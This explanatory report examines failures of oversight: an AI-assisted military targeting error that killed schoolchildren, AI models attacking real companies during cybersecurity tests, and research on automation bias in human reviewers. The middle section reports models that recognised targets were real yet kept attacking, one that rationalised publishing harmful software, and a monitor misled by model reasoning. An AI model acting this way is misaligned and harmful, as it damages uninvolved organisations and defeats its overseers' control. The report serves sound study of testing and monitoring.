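US doctrine provides for an optional step called target vetting, in which officials look for new imagery and for any disagreement about what a target is. Unlike many other steps, vetting directly tests the record. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for the opening day of a campaign. Centcom did vet targets before the war, but whether it used this formal process is unclear, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. A vetting team might have missed the analyst's remark because it was in an unconnected tool. New imagery would have given the team a better chance of catching the error.

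The second review would have come from specialists in preventing civilian harm. They map the people and buildings around a target, estimate how many civilians are there, and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. The Pentagon built up these teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in August 2021. About 200 people once did this work, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20. Centcom's team went from 10 people to one, though Centcom later refilled a handful of the posts to help with the Iran campaign.

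Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, according to officials involved in the inquiry. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations, so extra staff alone might have made no difference. They could not say whether a review would have caught the error. It seems fairly likely that one would have, because a specialist who maps civilian buildings has reason to search for schools, and this school had a website.

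Under US doctrine, the people who handle a target usually include intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Bloomberg's sources said that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. Each person who reviewed this target may have done the job correctly while assuming that the label was right. A lawyer, for example, could correctly conclude that US forces may attack a naval facility without learning that the site was a school. If all the reviewers rely on one record, five approvals are little better evidence than one, and automation bias may make the reviewers even less likely to question the record.

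### The dispute over Maven's role

Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven. They also said that the school site, with its old label, had gone into the system with other potential targets and come out as a recommended target for the first day. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the error.

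Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts partly supported the company. They said the government was primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but that users often come to expect a tool to do things the contract does not cover. This misunderstanding should have been easy to correct, because some Palantir employees worked in Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running and could presumably have explained what it did not check.

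Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blames the thousands of people who compile target lists over many years. Former military officials told him that the compound was probably on a list long before the war, and that reviewers working from outdated information would have had little reason to doubt it. He thinks AI would probably not have made the same mistake, because an internet search could have found the school. He also describes a weakness in the usual procedure, in which people review the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Software that compares new and old satellite images in detail is better than people at finding a new wall, but it is used only if a reviewer first notices something odd and asks for the comparison.

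Albergotti is right that the error began with people, because the database was wrong before Maven used it. His account of the final reviews is weaker evidence, since it describes how the US usually selects targets rather than what happened in this case. Bloomberg's sources, who took part in the inquiry, say Maven did more than pass the record on.

A person with the same record would probably have approved the same target, but Maven may still have mattered. Without it, staff might not have been able to prepare so many targets in a few days, in which case commanders would have had to shorten the list or delay the attack. Either could have given analysts more time for each site. The school might still have been on a shorter list, because the IRGC's navy was one of Centcom's main priorities. Former officials who spoke to O'Connor similarly thought that AI-supported systems largely worked as programmed,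 while the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

Much of the early argument was about Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Decoder reports that Maven contained Claude and that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Baker (2026) complains in *Kill Chain* that journalists and politicians asked whether Claude had chosen the school and paid almost no attention to Maven. The public evidence doesn't show whether Claude helped recommend this site, and it doesn't show that any AI system ordered the attack. Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said that people make the final decisions, and the retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had done so here.

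After the strike, Palantir gave Maven a new function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already found some anomalies. Its addition suggests that an automatic plausibility check was feasible. Such a check could have compared the military label with public maps, a step that some targeting experts now recommend, according to Bloomberg. The new function doesn't prove that Palantir was at fault, since a company can add a safety feature it had no obligation to provide.

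### The UN finding and the unpublished inquiry

In September 2026, the UN mission said there were reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It found that the US had failed in its duty to take every feasible step to confirm that the target was military, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". According to Zee News, the mission classed the strike as an indiscriminate attack.

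White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report. US officials have repeatedly said that the US does not target civilians, but that doesn't address the mission's finding about how well the US checked its target. CNN's account matters to that finding because an analyst's lost remark sounds like carelessness, whereas commanders knowingly setting aside warnings would be closer to what the mission described.

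Within about a week of the strike, two US officials told Reuters that American investigators suspected the US was responsible (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). The following week, the New York Times reported that Centcom had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is responsible for MIDB, according to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026). By September, the US government had still not publicly accepted responsibility.

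An Air Force general from outside Centcom led the full inquiry and submitted the results in April. In October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff that they intended to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. By late November, there was still no sign that the Pentagon had published it. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion. That deadline may have little effect while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is still under way, and giving the report to the committee would not make it public.

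### The Chinese ship incident

In another case, in the spring of 2026, a chatbot reportedly misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship, and officials discovered the error just before a boarding. How they checked is not well established, but they must have used evidence about the cargo besides the chatbot's answer, because the answer alone could not have shown that it was wrong. In Minab, as far as is known, no reviewer in the final approval process compared the military label with current evidence about the building.

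The officials may also have had an easier task because they had one ship to consider instead of a thousand targets. A mistaken boarding could have been dangerous, but the boarding party would have seen the cargo and could have left. The commanders in the Iran war could not correct a mistake after launching the missiles, so they had more reason to check the building first.

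## AI security tests that reached real companies

In Minab, a database wrongly labelled a school as a military site. In a series of security tests in 2026, AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were wrongly told they had no internet access, when a faulty setting had left the connection open. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations. All four developers had used the same contractor, Irregular.

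### Why developers let AI agents attack computers

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in many steps, using the result of each command to choose the next. In everyday use, a person may have to approve some commands, but nobody approved any in these tests. The runs that went wrong at Anthropic lasted 10 to 34 hours, and some contained around 2,000 actions.

Before releasing a model, developers want to know how much it could help a criminal hacker, so they can design suitable safeguards. A common test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into another machine and retrieve secret information, the "flag". Developers switch off the safeguards that would normally block such an attack to measure what the model can do without them. Instead, they rely on a sandbox, a closed environment that contains only fictional targets.

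The network setting that closes the sandbox is therefore a critical input, even though the model never reads it. If the setting is wrong, the same commands that solve the exercise can attack a real company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on this single layer of defence.

### What the developers disclosed

The developers' statements, and press reports about them, give these details:

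| Developer | When the model acted | Organisations affected | Time until discovery | How the developer found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | 3 | Up to 3 months | Its own search in July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | At least 1 | About 7 months | Its own search in August |
| OpenAI | Not disclosed | 1 | Not disclosed | Irregular, on 29 July |
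| Meta | Not disclosed | 1 | Not disclosed | Probably Irregular, in late July |
| Google | May | 3 | About 2 months | Irregular, in late July |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. The prompt told Anthropic's model Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but did not limit where Claude could look for the flag. In the most serious incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four separate runs, Claude had trouble with the simulated target, found the real company and attacked it. In another incident, Claude published harmful software in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the third, Claude lost contact with its target and attacked an unrelated company.

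On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed sandbox and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own records two days later, and within a day it had found the three incidents, in six of 141,006 runs. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July. The two affected organisations it could initially reach had noticed nothing. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Representative Casar complains that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

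The fourth incident supports that complaint. Anthropic found it only while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, because the July search had missed a set of tests with internet access. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious as these four.

Meta confirmed its case on 5 August. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), a spokesperson said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet". The model then exploited a weakness in another company's service. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called the statement very brief and vague. The statement omits what the model had been told about its surroundings. Mann, citing unnamed sources in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity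 Testing*, reports that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it changed the other company's internal systems.

Google confirmed its case on 18 September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal. TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* reports that Heather Adkins, Google's head of security engineering, said the model, Gemini, had accessed three websites it believed were part of the test. The task concerned a fictional company with the same name as a real one, but the reports do not say whether the prompt ruled out internet access. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) says Google did not announce the incidents earlier because Gemini had stopped by itself in each case, so the safety checks had worked as intended. That description is generous, because Gemini had already entered the three companies'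 systems when it stopped. By 18 September, Google had known about the incidents for about seven weeks, while its competitors were publishing their own cases.

### One contractor, two mistakes

Irregular builds and runs test environments for several leading developers. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company says all the public disclosures stem from one issue in a single test scenario, in which a malicious employee tries to reach a company's database. Irregular's engineers invented a company name and checked that nobody was using it, but they missed a little-known website with the same name. The company attributes this to "human oversight", meaning a slip.

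The details from the developers partly support this account. OpenAI (2026) also describes a fictional target whose name matched a real domain. Anthropic's model found user accounts on the real company's system, probably left by other AI models, so several developers' models may have attacked the same company. Nobody can therefore work out the number of victims by adding up the disclosures. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular has not supplied a total either.

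A single scenario can't explain all the incidents. Anthropic says that each of its first three involved a different fictional scenario and that the fourth came from another challenge. The harmful software had nothing to do with a company's name. There were two mistakes, the duplicated name and the open internet connection, and the connection was the more important one. The name gave the models a wrong target, much as the code DVL pointed NATS's software to North Dakota, but the models could not have reached that target without internet access.

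Irregular says the incidents were hard to detect because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's six runs were rarer, at about one in 23,500. Somebody who read a random 1% of all of Anthropic's runs would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six. Ordinary security alarms are little help, because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks the model is supposed to carry out.

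This explains why nobody noticed the attacks, but it is a poor excuse for missing the open connection. A tester could have found the connection before the first run by trying to open an outside website from inside the sandbox. Each developer could have run the same check itself. Instead, four competitors relied on one contractor, Irregular, and a mistake in its set-up caused failures for all of them.

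### Whether the setting or the model was at fault

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. Claude had been told to attack, with a false statement about its surroundings and no list of forbidden targets. Such exercises normally include realistic details, so a convincing website alone would not have shown that a target was real. The models also kept to their task and did not try to hide their actions.

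The January incident also supports this reading. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but a second misconfiguration, this time in Anthropic's own software, stopped the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times before the run ended. In the meantime, it attacked a real third party, which a working exit might well have prevented.

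By September, Anthropic had revised its assessment, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their situation. It now described their reasoning as biased and their behaviour as reckless. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, recognised in all four runs that the company was real and continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5, which published the harmful software, wrote early on that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then rationalised going ahead by concluding that the internet was simulated.

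Anthropic tested these explanations by replaying the recordings. Researchers stopped a run shortly before a harmful action, changed some of the preceding text, and let the model continue many times. For Opus 4.7 they counted how often it went on to interact with the real company's system:

| Change to the text | Model continued |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% |
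| Notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Most of the remaining 23% only read information. Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so more evidence made no difference. What mattered was the model's assumption that it was allowed to attack anything it could reach with the right name. A better prompt can correct this kind of assumption.

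Mythos 5's behavior is harder to excuse. When more signs of a real internet connection were added just before it committed to publishing the software, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of replays, as often as before. It always abandoned its original route only when a line of text stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

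Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the rest of the recording. The copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems, while the model's output during the incident clearly stated this for only 1% of its actions. However, the copies were asked directly whether the evidence came from real systems and had not been told there was no internet access, so part of the gap may be due to the false prompt. The replays are better evidence of a fault in the model, because the prompt was the same with and without the additional signs.

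An internal research model at Anthropic stopped when it recognised a real company, and in July Anthropic cited this as a hopeful sign. In later replays from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Google's report that Gemini stopped in all three cases is more encouraging, but without similar replays it's hard to tell whether Gemini would stop reliably.

A separate accident involved no false statement about internet access. In a test that began on 25 July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access. The prompt told them which simulated networks to attack and named several systems they could not attack. The instructions were still incomplete because they gave no rules for using the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, some agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations.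 OpenAI counts 19 events, two of them involving its own model.

Both readings are partly right. The incidents at Irregular would not have happened with a closed connection, and a human tester might also have mistaken a company with the right name for the target. But a human who had to search for money to register an account, as Mythos 5 did, would probably have asked whether this was still part of the exercise.

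### Changes to testing and monitoring

Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on 23 July and had resumed both internal and external ones by 31 August. It has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow new rules:

- Testers check the isolation before every evaluation, and have the model itself look for ways out under close supervision.
- They confirm that the task can be solved, since models tend to look elsewhere when it can't.
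- The prompt lists permitted and forbidden targets, and states limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts that may be false.
- A monitor follows the run as it happens, alerts a person and ends the run if the model leaves the permitted area.

The first rule deals most directly with what went wrong at Irregular. The third rule may be less reliable in long runs. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted targets into the Mythos 5 recording, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays, but in only 40% when three more steps followed the reminder. A limit stated at the beginning might keep a model from starting an attack, which would be easier than stopping one, but its influence could fade over a run of 2,000 actions.

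Monitoring can work quickly. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers three days after its test began and contained the activity within about an hour. However, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning can repeat the model's mistake. One of Anthropic's existing monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning described everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and kept only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic says its new monitors, which block an action before it happens, reliably catch such behaviour.

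Newer models have improved, but not enough to make these measures unnecessary. In 150 simulated runs based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. Another AI model was trying to provoke bad behaviour in these runs, so the rates in ordinary use should be much lower. When the models concluded that the environment was simulated, they were correct.

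Irregular has disabled the scenario and says it has added safeguards. It plans to check invented names again before each run, since someone can register a matching website at any time. It also plans to publish a white paper on safe testing, which OpenAI has offered to support. Google says it worked with Irregular on changes to its tests. When Meta confirmed its case, it had announced only an investigation. METR's inquiry into Anthropic's incidents gives METR access to records and staff and has an initial term of eight weeks, which the two organizations can extend.

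Most of these measures are voluntary. In an August letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure. A duty to disclose would have mattered in Google's case, which became public only because a newspaper reported it.

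## Why reviewers miss these errors and what helps them

In the AI security tests, nobody approved the models' commands before they ran, but in most of the other cases somebody could have stopped the action and didn't. Experiments can show why, because the researchers know which answers are wrong and can count how many a reviewer catches. Researchers have also tested remedies, and several obvious ones helped little.

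### How many errors a reviewer leaves

Suppose an automated system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 10 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors leaves 4. A second reviewer who is equally good and works independently catches 60% of those 4:

errors left = 10 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.6

This holds only if the errors that got past the first reviewer are no harder for the second. Suppose instead that both read the same summary, which hides 3 of the 10 errors. Each reviewer catches 6 of the other 7, so each still has a catch rate of 60%. Together they miss the 3 hidden errors and, on average, 0.14 of the others (7 × 1/7 × 1/7), or about 3.1 in total. If the summary hides all 4 errors that the first reviewer missed, all 4 remain after the second review.

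Reviewers also stop correct decisions. If this reviewer wrongly stops 2% of the 9,990 correct ones, that makes about 200 false alarms alongside the 6 errors caught. The reviewer is then right about 98% of the time, while someone who approves everything unread is right 99.9% of the time. Judging reviewers by overall accuracy would therefore favor the one who catches no errors.

### Deference to a wrong answer

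Automation bias is easiest to measure when researchers supply the wrong answers themselves. In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each image. Its first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists' own ratings were correct this often:

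| Radiologists | AI suggestion correct | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists rated more than half of the images incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions that the AI was simulated, so the figures do not apply directly to practice. The comparison is also between right and wrong suggestions, so it can't show how the radiologists would have rated the same 12 images with no suggestion.

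*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* made that comparison in a smaller experiment, in which nine readers rated 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so 19 times in both conditions. That is encouraging, but the group was tiny, and the mammography results suggest that experience protects reviewers only partially.

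Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

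The 14-point gap is an average over all six cases, three of which had correct advice, so the gap on the three flawed cases was presumably about twice as large. Automation bias may not explain all of it. The control group had correct advice on all six cases, so the gap reflects both the harm from the errors and the help the other doctors missed.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 doctors trained in AI, again with errors in three of six recommendations. One group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. It scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations, although the true gain could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The traffic light was based on the average rating from three other language models.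 Those models could probably detect an error that a researcher had planted, but they may share a mistake that arises naturally in ChatGPT. The light would then be green, giving the doctors another reason to accept the wrong answer.

### When a machine's label changes the review

The experiments above do not show whether people defer to machines more than to other people. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* They asked education experts to review the same student work with the same deliberately wrong score, and changed only whether they attributed the score to a person or an AI system. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the participants were more than 1,300 teachers from Greece.

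When the score was too harsh, teachers' corrected marks were 22% further from the objective mark if the score was labelled as an AI's. When the score was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. The teachers seem to have taken strictness as a sign of competence, since their views of the algorithm's ability and responsibility explained more than half of the effect. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI score.

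Hiding the label might therefore help with harsh errors, but reviewers would lose information they need for other purposes, such as knowing which mistakes to expect. The experiment also gives a reason not to treat automation bias as a single level of trust that training can lower, because a reviewer can be too trusting about one kind of error while being suitably strict about another.

Some reviewers trust AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and a warning to be more sceptical would make this worse. They also treated the AI's opinion and their own as independent pieces of evidence, although both came partly from the same image.

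*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Adding a person to an accurate system can therefore add more errors than it removes. The average result doesn't show that AI made people worse, because the comparison is with the better of the two.

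### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers can record their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer, so that the answer can't shape it, but the evidence for this remedy is mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used AI as either a first or a second opinion. In both arrangements, doctors diagnosed better than with conventional resources, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

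People can also abandon a judgement they have already written down. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then see the answer of an AI system called CORA and revise their own if they wished. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But physicians gave up their correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they had been right and CORA was wrong.

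Judging first still leaves a record of every disagreement, a benefit these averages don't capture. The organisation can send those disagreements to a third person instead of letting the reviewer settle them alone. However, someone has to work through each case in full, so the AI saves little or no time.

### Loss of attention during long monitoring

A reviewer who would recognise an error may not be paying attention when it appears. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this problem in the 1940s because radar operators were missing submarines. In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), he had observers watch a clock hand that moved one step a second and occasionally jumped two. They missed roughly 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in each of the next three half-hours, although the task got no harder and they had nothing else to do.

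Mackworth found that alternating half-hour spells of watching and rest prevented the decline, but this takes two people to do one person's watching. Telling observers after each signal whether they had caught it also helped, but an employer can give this feedback only if it already knows about the signals.

Unlike Mackworth's observers, the operator in Tempe chose to look at a phone. A rest schedule wouldn't have stopped her, but surveillance might have helped more. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite an experiment in which filming people as they searched images improved their detection overall. Filming did not remove the extra misses that occur when targets are rare, which have a different cause.

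### Why people miss rare errors

Airport screeners and radiologists can look at each image for as long as they choose, so a brief lapse in attention need not make them miss anything. They still miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In the best-known experiment, by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched simulated baggage images for a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, they missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Real targets can be even rarer. Breast screening in North America finds about three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

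People could miss more targets when targets are rare because they become worse at telling a target from a harmless object, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate these explanations. When targets were rare, the amount of evidence people required rose by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their ability to tell targets from harmless objects did not reliably change. The increase in evidence required was not reliably smaller for professionals than for novices.

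The true effect is probably somewhat smaller. Small studies reported the most extreme results, a possible sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects had usable data. The shift was also larger in experiments that told people after every image whether they had been right. Most reviewers outside a laboratory don't get such feedback, so the shift may be smaller for them.

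If reviewers have only become more reluctant to object, any remedy that makes them less reluctant will also produce more false alarms. Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and that these increased false alarms. Other researchers used an eye tracker to show people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at, but this didn't change how thoroughly they searched.

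### Planted test errors

The bursts suggest that employers could plant known errors among the real cases and tell reviewers afterwards whether they caught them. Many countries already require this at airports, where software adds fake weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags. The software gives screeners immediate feedback and tracks each person's performance.

Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. One image in ten contained a T. Adding 50 test images to every 250 real ones, with feedback on the test images only, improved detection in the real ones. The test images worked equally well whether the researchers scattered or grouped them. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. Students spent about 3 seconds on an image before reporting no target, up from 2.8.

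In further experiments, however, when students had to look for both Ts and Os, the tests mainly helped them find the letter that appeared more often in the tests. A hospital that tested its pharmacists with planted tenfold overdoses might therefore make them better at spotting tenfold overdoses but no better at spotting a drug meant for another patient.

Chen and Howe (2016) reported a less favourable result in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. They compared planted tests with the system used in the Australian state of Victoria, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third decides if they disagree. In the planted-test system, one person read each image and spent the time saved on test images that always contained a target. In the experiment with the more realistic images, planted tests led volunteers to detect more targets but also raise more false alarms, and they became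 no better at telling targets from harmless shapes. The researchers advised against a clinical trial. They had meant to keep the workload equal, but in the first experiment people took 22.8 seconds to report no target in the planted-test system and 13.5 seconds in the Victorian one.

Planting enough errors to change a reviewer's expectations can also be expensive. Chen and Howe raised the share of images with a target to 44%. To do the same for 10,000 decisions with 10 real errors, an employer would have to add *x* planted ones:

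(10 + *x*) ÷ (10,000 + *x*) = 0.44, so *x* ≈ 7,840

Raising the share of errors to 10% would take 1,100 planted errors, and raising it to 1% would take only about 90. It is uncertain whether 1% is enough to keep reviewers alert, but the employer could measure their catch rate quite well with 90 planted errors, which isn't possible with only the 10 real ones. The employer must also make sure that a planted error can't take effect if the reviewer approves it. This is easy with a picture of a gun but harder with a prescription that a robot is about to fill.

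### Whether a second reviewer is independent

Becker and colleagues cite one study in which double review reduced the tendency to miss rare targets and one in which it did not. In Wolfe's experiment, the second searcher tended to miss the same targets as the first, according to Chen and Howe. When this happens, the 4 remaining errors stay close to 4 instead of falling to 1.6.

Two reviewers can miss the same error because it is hard to see, even when neither knows the other's opinion. Hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second is therefore necessary but not sufficient. A second reviewer is more useful when they start from different evidence, such as the patient instead of the prescription, or a recent photograph instead of the database entry. This kind of review takes at least as long as the first, because collecting different evidence takes longer than rereading the same page.

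### Time and caseload

Extra time alone does little to prevent missed targets. In easy searches, people sometimes miss targets because they press "no target" out of habit. A short delay or a chance to correct the response fixes these misses, but neither helped in difficult searches. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable link between time limits and the shift towards reporting no target, though tasks with tight limits may also have been simpler in other ways.

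More time should help reviewers when they can use it to verify the system's output. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people become more likely to defer to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to verify. More time with the same outdated record would not have helped the commanders who approved the target in Minab.

Such checks make review expensive. Reviewing 10,000 decisions takes about 28 hours at 10 seconds each and 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks, at two minutes each. An employer that can't pay for this might have its reviewer check only a tenth of the decisions thoroughly. If that tenth is chosen at random and the reviewer catches 90% of the errors in it, they catch 0.9 of the 10 errors on average, compared with 6 when quickly reviewing everything. If an automatic filter puts 8 of the errors into that tenth, the reviewer catches 7.2. Limiting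 the caseload therefore works only with more staff or a good way of choosing cases, and the reviewer never sees the errors that a filter misses.

Software developers face this trade-off when an AI agent asks permission for each step. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of these requests. As with hospital alerts, the rate alone doesn't show how many of those approvals were mistakes. To find out whether users read the requests, researchers would have to plant some that no careful person would approve.

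### Explanations and access to the evidence

Reviewers often see a conclusion without the data behind it, and the benefit of showing them more depends on what is added. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, who rated their concern about each of 10 patients from 0 to 10. All of them saw the patients' vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's prediction of an emergency, its notes on the relevant data, both or neither.

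*How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) reports that accurate AI predictions improved participants' performance by 50 to 60%. When the prediction was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%, presumably because participants worried more about the stable patients than about the ones in danger. The notes made very little difference, even when they contradicted the prediction. The AI showed its prediction as a solid red bar, which overrode everything else on the screen.

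The participants had the evidence in front of them, so access alone was not enough. Explanations do not reliably solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

CORA, the dermatology system, displayed the guidelines, textbooks and case reports behind each answer. Physicians judged whether at least one of these sources supported the answer before they decided whether to change their own:

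| Situation | Good response | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Adopts CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | Keeps own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Sources therefore helped physicians correct themselves but also made wrong answers more persuasive. The second row rests on only 48 decisions, and whether the sources supported the answer wasn't randomized, so a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read the source more generously. The net effect was still good because CORA was usually right. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. A system that was wrong more often, or that cited sources more loosely, could do more harm than good.

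Reviewers may benefit more from evidence that the AI does not have. In the radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, contextual information about the patient improved radiologists' performance on average, while AI predictions did not. This also fits the arithmetic of the second reviewer, because a source the AI never used is less likely to contain the AI's mistake.

### What Article 14 requires

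Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. For most systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk AI to give overseers the necessary training and authority.

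The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act excludes military systems and software that only follows rules written by people, so it would not have covered the targeting in Minab or NATS's flight plan software even if they had been in the EU.

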